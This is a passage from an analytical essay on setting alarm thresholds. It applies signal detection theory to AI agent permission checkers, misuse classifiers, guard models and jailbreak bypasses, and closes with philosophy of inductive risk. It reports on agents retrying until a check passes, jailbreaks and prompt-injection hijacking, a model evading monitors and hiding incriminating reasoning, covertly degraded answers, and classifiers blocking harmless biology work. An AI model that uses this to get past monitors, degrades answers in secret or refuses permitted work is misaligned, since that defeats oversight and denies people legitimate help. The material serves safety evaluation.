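| A language model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

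The language model escalated all seven excess actions, and people then approved 46% of them. Users who wrote their own rules chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Not every approval was a mistake, because a user might well welcome some of these actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But more users in this group approved reading private messages than in either of the other groups.

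Users also silence these alarms. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request had not explained what the command would do.

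AI companies have responded by putting another model between the agent and the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval. A reviewing model examined the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and the other 3 reached a person. A person who gets 3 requests instead of 720 has more reason to read them, but never sees the 713 actions that the model approved. The reviewing model caught about 90% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

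Anthropic's version has two automatic steps and makes the same trade-off as the cargo scanners. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and that a slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. The slower check also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the slower check would raise precision from about 1% to 17%.

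A blocked agent can try again, and the system stops to involve the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, since the agent usually finds another route. But an agent that keeps trying also gets several chances to pass the check. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time.

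### When both checks miss the same cases

Two checkers that each miss 10% of threats would together miss only 1% if their errors were unrelated. Unfamiliar threats make unrelated errors unlikely. Suppose 90% of threats are familiar and each checker misses 2% of those, while the other 10% are unfamiliar and each checker misses 82% of those. Each checker still misses 10% of all threats. But together they miss 6.8%, nearly all of it unfamiliar, even if their errors are independent within each group. An operator who tested the checkers separately and assumed their errors were unrelated would underestimate the pair's miss rate by a factor of almost seven.

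In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, or 5%. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. Having similar people review everything the classifier passed would therefore raise the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The figure needed before adding a second check is the share of the existing check's misses that it would catch. Here, the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% would have overstated that share nearly threefold.

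Checkers that share a sensor, training data or a summary of the evidence are likely to share blind spots, which is why agreement between Patriot batteries was such weak evidence. Hossain and colleagues' monitor found 89.2% of violations in a separate test without volunteers. A reviewer who relies on its summaries will not be warned about the violations it misses. Even with correct summaries, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in which the problem spanned several earlier steps, the same number as with the plain log.

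Giving each checker different information is more promising than adding another checker of the same kind. Anthropic's classifier does not see the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so neither the agent's arguments nor text on a hostile web page can lead it to approve an action. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could still write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the restricted area, which the reviewer does not check.

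The user knows what they meant to allow, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not mentioned overwriting the project's history. People who are bad at spotting a dangerous command may still be good at saying whether they meant to allow it.

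## Thresholds in the classifiers that guard AI models

Companies that run large AI models also monitor their use with smaller AI systems called misuse classifiers. A misuse classifier reads a user's request and the model's answer, and stops the exchange if either appears to involve help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It constantly receives unfamiliar inputs, because users can type anything and those who want a forbidden answer keep trying new wordings.

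Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds such a classifier. Staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, that separates permitted content from content the classifier should catch. They use the rules to produce training examples, train the classifier on those examples, and check that it still catches harmful requests.

When the classifier raises an alarm, the system can refuse to answer, or it can pass the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, because a user with a harmless question still gets an answer, so the best threshold is lower. Suppose the false alarms in the worked example were refusals, and an answer from a weaker model is a tenth as bad for an innocent user. With a fallback, a miss is then as bad as 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, and the best threshold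 falls from 2.15 to 1.0. This works only if the weaker model can't give much dangerous help.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They are also meant to block high-risk "dual use" work, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, until the company can better identify legitimate users. They allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but block a large fraction of them. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging, but sometimes block it by mistake.

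The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. In the two-curve model, adding this margin means lowering the threshold, for instance from 2.15 to 1.0 in the worked example.

A margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that lowers the score of every familiar threat by one standard deviation. With the threshold at 2.15, the hit rate falls from 44% to 13%. With the threshold at 1.0, it falls from 84% to 50%, which is still higher than the 44% that the 2.15 threshold achieves without the attack.

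The four categories complicate the meaning of "false alarm". A consultant who tests a client's network with permission is harmless, yet blocking her request is correct under Anthropic's policy. A company can block fewer harmless people by raising the threshold, improving the classifier's sensitivity, or rewriting the rules for what it should catch. A fall in blocked requests doesn't show which of these the company did.

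### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Requests flagged by Fable's classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users were notified. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safety margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. The classifiers diverted most biology and chemistry requests of any kind.

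Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and some of the blocked ones were harmful, so this figure isn't a false-alarm rate. But it helps give a rough estimate of the alarms' precision. If 5% of sessions set off the classifier and one session in 1,000 involved a person with harmful aims, at most 2% of the flagged sessions would be real threats.

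The evidence about misses at launch came from people trying to defeat the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. These results suggest that the classifiers were hard to beat, but they don't measure the miss rate for unpublished techniques.

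On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. It had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. If so, the classifier let through something it should have blocked under its own settings, but the miss gave an attacker almost nothing new. The argument is sound, though convenient for Anthropic. The government's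 response shows that a miss can harm a company far more than the answer itself harms anyone.

Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to catch the reported behaviour. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but the company didn't publish how many more.

A lower threshold would explain the increase in both hits and false alarms. Training on the reported behaviour may also have increased the classifier's sensitivity to it, but without false-alarm rates from before and after, nobody outside the company can tell how much the threshold fell and how much sensitivity rose. The 99% figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch the next technique. When Tehabsim and colleagues tuned a jailbreak detector to one family of attacks, it caught fewer attacks from the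 other families.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. Staff had rewritten its rules, with advice from outside experts, to describe permitted uses in detail. In the company's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says that the boundary moved to allow more harmless requests and that the classifier also became better at telling them from dual-use ones.

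An 85% reduction in false alarms can have very different effects on how many threats a classifier misses. Suppose a classifier has a threshold of 1.0 and a d′ of 2, so it flags 16% of harmless requests and catches 84% of threats. Cutting its false alarms by 85%, to 2.4%, requires a threshold of about 1.98. If d′ stays at 2, the hit rate falls to 51%. To keep the hit rate at 84%, d′ would have to rise to about 3. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but doesn't give a hit rate.

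The announcements give no miss rate for the biology classifier, before or after the change. For cybersecurity, they give results for one reported technique and for a partner's test with known techniques, but no overall miss rate for the new classifier. A detailed breakdown of misses might help attackers choose what to try. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate on a fixed private test would reveal much less, but would still show whether sensitivity had improved.

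After the June dispute, Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Four scores determine the level, from 0 to 4: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, but would be level 0 today because every scanner detects it.

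This is a sensible way to estimate how bad a miss is, which the threshold formula requires. But it applies only to jailbreaks that have already been found, so a designer choosing a threshold beforehand still has to guess how severe the undiscovered ones will be.

### What the false alarms cost

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got an answer from the weaker model. The same question got a normal response soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

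Independent testers had trouble measuring the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's own figure.

| Requests | Refused or diverted |
|---|---|
| All users' sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's collection of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
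| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The differences come mainly from the traffic. An average of 5% across all users is a poor guide for a biologist whose every question counts as suspicious, or for a company whose customers don't resemble the average user.

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what happens next. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93.18% accuracy for Fable when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The classifier therefore blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered that share correctly. Each refusal was a failure for developers who had not switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8, while users with the fallback lost little on this test.

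A weaker model is a worse substitute when the work is harder. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, though some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

The August update helped patients, students and clinicians more than it helped scientists. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Trusted-access programmes are meant to help these researchers by removing some safeguards for people the company has vetted.

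The safeguards also reduce users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for that period.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Another safeguard at Fable's launch deliberately made answers less effective, without telling users, when their requests appeared to concern the development of the most advanced language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

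The policy infuriated researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity. A spokesperson said users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

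Attackers who can see a block know that their attempt failed, and can keep changing the request until one succeeds. People who don't know about a safeguard have no reason to work around it, so hiding it could in principle let the operator use a narrower margin and flag fewer harmless requests. In this case, though, Anthropic had already published the policy, so any rival who read the system card knew to look for weakened answers.

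But a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. An innocent user who gets a bad answer may rely on it, and doesn't know to rephrase the question or try another model. Researchers who test the system may publish misleadingly low scores. The operator also loses the complaints that would have revealed the false alarms. When each false alarm does more harm, the formula gives a higher threshold, which catches fewer threats. Even a false alarm rate of 0.03% can be too high if it leaves every user wondering whether a poor answer was deliberate.

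### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

Anyone building a product on a language model can add a ready-made misuse classifier, usually called a guard model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, which the guard models' developers could have used in training, and 145 were new.

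The most accurate model was Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which classified 85.3% of all the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. Because 135 of the new prompts were harmful and only ten were harmless, its accuracy on them is close to its hit rate. The published totals imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

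Young suggests that models whose accuracy falls less may be better choices where new attacks are likely. One is Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, whose accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 51.0%. But it also got 36% of all the harmless prompts wrong, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. If those errors were false alarms, d′ on the new prompts was about 0.4 for LlamaGuard and 0.9 for Qwen3Guard. LlamaGuard caught more of the new attacks mostly because it flagged more prompts, harmful or not. A buyer who wants to catch more attacks could instead lower the threshold on Qwen3Guard, provided it outputs a score.

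Young wrote a small sample of new prompts in styles he expected to work. Many resembled ordinary business or research requests, so they test how a model handles ambiguity as well as novelty. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, and Young can't prove that the public prompts were in the models' training data. Still, a drop from nine in ten to about one in three is far too large to attribute to the sample size.

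In an even more extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, had an F1 of 1.0 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data but an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts, where it caught none of the harmful ones. On the same prompts, the paper's own detector reached an F1 of 0.714 at its most favourable threshold, catching 85% of the harmful prompts and flagging 53% of the harmless ones. If half the prompts were harmful, as these figures imply, flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.667.

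### Monitors that approve agents' actions

Published error rates vary widely for the classifiers that approve an AI agent's actions in place of tired users. The table gives miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode, from tests that used different versions of the product.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions approved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
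| Dangerous commands also shown to human testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, tested by outside researchers | 54% |
| Highest rate in another outside test | 81% |

The first four figures come from Anthropic's own reports. The last comes second-hand from *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which also reports that 36.8% of the actions in that test fell outside the classifier's scope. No threshold can catch an action that the classifier never scores, as with the object detectors that missed a camel on the road.

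In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests often left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that exceeded what was allowed and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. OpenAI's Codex approved 93% and blocked 10%, and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80% and blocked 31%.

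None of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, and d′ was close to zero for all of them. They differed mainly in how readily they blocked anything. Claude Code's checker missed far fewer forbidden actions than Codex's, but it also blocked far more permitted ones.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to more capable checkers from the same companies, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but the stronger model had declined every request for a detailed check, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, blocks rose from 23 to 134.

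The checkers lacked information they needed. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for instance that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain user and project, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
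|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. The separation between the two curves, d′, rose from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5. The samples are small, and the checkers are inconsistent. Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three runs on the same 24 forbidden actions. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's instructions would be. But when the agents themselves received these sentences and started the tasks over, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

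Some of the remaining misses came from the rule for combining evidence. Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with the added sentences, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed limited or reversible. Approving a reversible action on weak evidence is reasonable under the cost formula, but it is a mistake if the user meant the limit to be absolute.

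Better information also seems to explain part of the classifier's improvement against attacks on auto mode built by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Anthropic responded to the attacks mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the revised version, so part of the gain could still have come from a lower threshold.

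A monitor's results also depend on the agent it watches. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, web pages and other material contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode's monitor, so there were few successful attacks for it to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without a monitor and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

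### Different thresholds for different users

OpenAI also combines classifiers with a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but what it blocks depends on who is asking. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts assessed as higher risk. Vetted security professionals get more access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

This follows from the formula because the base rate differs between groups of users. If one input in ten from a suspicious account is a threat, instead of one in 1,000 as in the worked example, the best threshold for that account falls to about −0.2. The monitor then catches 99% of the familiar threats and flags 58% of the harmless requests. The assessment of accounts is itself a monitor, with its own misses and false alarms. If the company wrongly classes an innocent person's account as suspicious, that person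 would find the product close to useless. An attacker can also escape suspicion by opening a new account, which has no record.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't give the share of harmless security requests that each model refused, so the figures don't show whether Astra is better at identifying harmful requests or just refuses more requests overall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, but it describes a different, broader set of tests and gives no numbers. Before the launch, the company warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

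Another set of classifiers monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they flag something, a user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action, while a task running through the programming interface stops. False alarms are therefore more disruptive for automated services that nobody is watching. Misses may also become more common as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

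A developer that cannot find an acceptable threshold can also withhold the model. Anthropic considered this for Fable 5 but decided that blocking almost all of biology was better than delaying the launch by weeks or months. In November 2026, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

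## Why choosing a threshold is a value judgement

Anthropic could measure how many biology questions Fable 5's classifier blocked, but it had to make a value judgement about whether releasing the model sooner justified blocking nearly all of them. It had to weigh a biologist's lost work against the chance of helping someone build a weapon. Philosophers call the general problem inductive risk, the risk of error that comes with accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. They have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can leave such value judgements to other people.

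### The argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that doing science requires ethical judgements. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

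The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to the steps that produce the evidence. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) mentions the example of recording a tumour as malignant or not. Similar judgements affect a monitor before anyone sets its threshold. People who label training examples for a misuse classifier have to decide how to label doubtful requests, and if they usually label them harmful, the classifier will give similar requests higher scores.

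Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. He gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, yet the same test results might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children.

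Anyone who sells a monitor would do well to have it report readings or probabilities, so that users can set their own thresholds. If laboratories had reported HIV test results this way instead of applying the manufacturer's threshold, blood banks and clinics could each have chosen their own.

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can avoid this value judgement by reporting probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which also requires a value judgement. He is partly right, since a designer must decide how many test cases are enough before publishing a hit rate. But the designer can also publish the margin of error, and a slightly wrong probability usually does less harm than a wrong decision to act. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that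 Rudner's argument is flawed, and revises it to argue that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

### Monitors that must act

When a monitor has to act within seconds, nobody has time to read a probability and weigh the consequences. With a Patriot battery in automatic mode, whoever set the rule made the decision in advance. Jeffrey could rightly reply that this person acted as a decision-maker, not as a scientist. His division of labour still holds if the responsible people knowingly choose the rule beforehand. But often whoever wrote the default setting makes the choice. A program that produces accurate probabilities and flags everything above 0.5 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, even if the programmer picked 0.5 only because it was halfway.

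Unfamiliar inputs are a more serious problem for Jeffrey, because his expert needs a probability to report. A classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer on such inputs, and a novelty score doesn't show how likely they are to be dangerous.

Jeffrey recognised that statisticians often had no grounds for assigning a probability. He discussed the minimax rule as an alternative, though he called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". But to use minimax, a designer still has to assign a loss to each kind of error. In the worked example, it flagged 68% of harmless inputs, and a designer who rejects that result has made a judgement about how many innocent people a monitor may stop. Without probabilities, more of the decision depends on value judgements. Having a monitor return "unknown" is more honest than having it invent a probability, but someone still has to decide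 whether to hold an unknown input, let it pass or send it to a reviewer.

### Values are not enough without a base rate

Rudner's rule that more serious mistakes require stronger evidence leaves out how common the threat is. Kaivanto and Steel restate his argument in signal detection theory, where the formula for the optimal threshold requires the base rate as well as how bad each kind of error is. They take a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1 and assume that missing a case is as bad as 400 false alarms. With those values fixed, they calculate the best threshold for three populations.

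| Population | Cases per 100,000 people | Healthy people flagged | Ill people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1.6% | 14% |
| Romania | 118 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 870 | 78% | 96% |

Health ministries with identical values should therefore use very different thresholds, and a critic can't call a ministry callous or timid just from its threshold and how bad each kind of error would be. Some philosophers argue that the usual 5% limit on false positives in science is too strict where a false negative would be far worse. Kaivanto and Steel reply that whether it is too strict depends on what proportion of the tested hypotheses are true. If d′ is 2 and a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive, the 5% limit is right when false hypotheses outnumber true ones by about 36 to 1.

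The formula multiplies the cost ratio by the odds against a threat, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect on the threshold. The claim that the base rate affects the threshold much more than costs do is therefore slightly overstated. But base rates often vary more than costs, and people are more likely to forget them.

Their analysis also shows that values affect the balance of errors less as sensitivity improves. The next table applies this to the worked example, where one input in 1,000 is a threat. It adds a better detector, with a d′ of 4, and a case in which every threat is unfamiliar, with a d′ of 0.5.

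| Sensitivity (d′) | If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catches 92%, flags 0.5% of harmless inputs | Catches 98%, flags 2.3% |
| 2 | Catches 44%, flags 1.6% | Catches 84%, flags 16% |
| 0.5 | Catches and flags almost nothing | Catches 60%, flags 40% |

The value judgement in choosing a threshold matters most where the evidence is worst. With an excellent detector, two people who disagree tenfold about the harm of a miss could probably accept the same threshold. For the unfamiliar threats, the one who thinks a miss is more harmful would stop 40% of harmless inputs, while the other would practically switch the monitor off.

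### Working backwards from a threshold

As with the alarm budget, one can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how bad a miss would have to be to justify a given threshold. Kaivanto and Steel stress that this finds the values that would justify the threshold, not the motives of the people who set it, who may have chosen it out of habit.

According to figures that Kaivanto and Steel cite, tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. A prison that used the American threshold from the first table would be acting as if missing a prisoner's tuberculosis were only as bad as 23 false alarms, instead of 400. Kaivanto and Steel say one can interpret this practice as valuing the lives of people in the high-risk group less.

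Inferring from a threshold how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm requires a reliable base rate. In the worked example, a threshold of 2.15 implies that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms if one input in 1,000 is a threat, and as bad as 10,000 false alarms if one in 100,000 is. Nobody knows the base rate of an unfamiliar threat, so an operator can defend almost any threshold by assuming a base rate that justifies it.

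Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, applied this framework to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which gives air passengers risk scores and sends some of those who seem low-risk through a faster line. The researchers thought officials were already making an implicit trade-off between the two errors, which some of the people affected might not accept. They could not calculate this trade-off because they lacked the data to estimate how well the scores separated passengers. Their report contains no survey, and its numbers are hypothetical.

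A cautious threshold keeps many low-risk passengers out of the faster line. Suppose officials want no more than 1% of the passengers who are not low-risk to get into that line. If the scores have a d′ of 1, about 90% of low-risk passengers would have to use the ordinary line. With a d′ of 2, about 62% still would.

The report also shows how easily a value judgement can go unnoticed. In the introductory example, the researchers choose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the shares of each group that the test classifies correctly) and call it optimal. It's optimal only if the rarity of one group exactly offsets the greater harm of misclassifying its members. The researchers rightly state elsewhere that the trade-off is "an inherently subjective value judgment", and this applies to their own example.

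TSA staff told the researchers that the agency did not use a fixed threshold. It chose passengers for the faster line partly at random, favoring those with better scores, so that an attacker could not count on being chosen. In the researchers' calculations, a moderate amount of randomness increased the expected loss from errors by about 30% with a d′ of 1, and nearly doubled it with a d′ of 2. They did not measure how many attackers the randomness would deter, which officials would need to know to judge whether it was worth the extra errors.

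### Asking people which errors they accept

In *Perceptions of Randomized Security Schedules*, Scurich and John (2014) asked participants to choose between a venue that searched everyone and one that searched people at random. Both venues had the same chance of finding contraband, which was set at 1 in 10, 1 in 4 or 1 in 2. Participants had no general preference, but they rated random searches as more convenient and searching everyone as fairer and safer. Error rates alone would not have predicted those ratings.

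*Valuing equal protection in aviation security screening* measured how much money, time, convenience and safety American travellers would give up for equal treatment. Newswise's *Study reveals what air travelers will tolerate for non-discriminatory security screening* (2017) reports that many were willing to give up equal protection but were most opposed to selection by demographic group.

Criminal courts can make the same two kinds of error, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Jurists have traditionally thought the first worse, while college students seem largely indifferent, according to an abstract by Scurich in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015). In *Justice before expediency*, participants judged laws against "proxy crimes", conduct banned because it tends to accompany something harmful. They cared mainly about how many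 harmless people a law would catch and much less about how many offenders it would miss. But when asked to justify their decisions, they talked about how well the law would fight crime. A survey could therefore find that people weigh the two errors differently in their choices than in the reasons they give.

People also disagree about which error is worse. *Preferences for criminal justice error types* found that gender, race and concern about crime affect which error Americans prefer to avoid. Some of this disagreement probably arises because people expect to suffer from different errors.

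### Errors that fall on different people

A false alarm harms the person it stops, while a miss harms the victims, who may never have had any contact with the monitored system. The operator pays for reviewing alarms or passes the expense on to customers or taxpayers. Anyone who uses a single cost ratio to set the threshold is combining these harms and expenses as if they all fell on one person.

Two operators can both use the formula and choose different thresholds if each counts only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose the total harm from a miss in the worked example is 100 times the total harm from a false alarm. An operator that suffers a tenth of the harm from misses but half of the harm from false alarms will treat a miss as only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It will prefer a threshold of about 2.96, which catches 17% of the familiar threats, compared with 44% at the threshold based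 on total harm. Another operator, which gets the full blame for every miss but suffers only a tenth of the harm from false alarms, will prefer a threshold of 1.0 and flag 16% of harmless inputs instead of 1.6%.

Published cost ratios can also depend on whose interests are counted. The 400-to-1 ratio for tuberculosis comes from Lusted's 1971 work on physicians' attitudes. His list of things to value included the benefit to the patient and to society, along with the doctor's self-esteem, reputation and professional fee. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a medical threshold should reflect the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the health system, but their mathematics can't determine which.

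An average can also hide a group that gets a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose 10% of a classifier's harmless users write in an unfamiliar dialect, which raises their scores by one standard deviation. At a threshold of 2.15, the classifier flags 12.5% of this group and 1.6% of the other users. The overall false-alarm rate is 2.7%, but a tenth of the users get nearly half of the false alarms. Novelty monitors are especially likely to concentrate false alarms in this way. Limiting each group's false-alarm rate would prevent an operator from meeting an overall target at one group's expense.

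An average error rate also hides repeated errors against the same people. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a border agency might stop every traveller about once in 100 trips, or it might stop the same 1% of travellers on every trip because their names resemble a name on a list. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group that challenged the US no-fly list in court, reported that its clients in the case were all American Muslims and that its experts had found a very high error rate. The ACLU was a party to the dispute and its clients were not a random sample, but an average error rate would not show whether the complaint was justified.

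### Who should choose

When a monitor's errors harm almost no one but its user, as with a spam filter, the user should choose the threshold, starting from a reasonable default. The choice is harder when the errors harm other people.

| Who chooses | What they know best | Main temptation | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results | To set whatever sells or avoids scandal | Customers, and sometimes courts |
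| Operator | Its own traffic and staff | To ignore harm to outsiders | Its owners or superiors |
| Regulator | Results from many operators | To avoid the error that makes the news | Legislators and courts |
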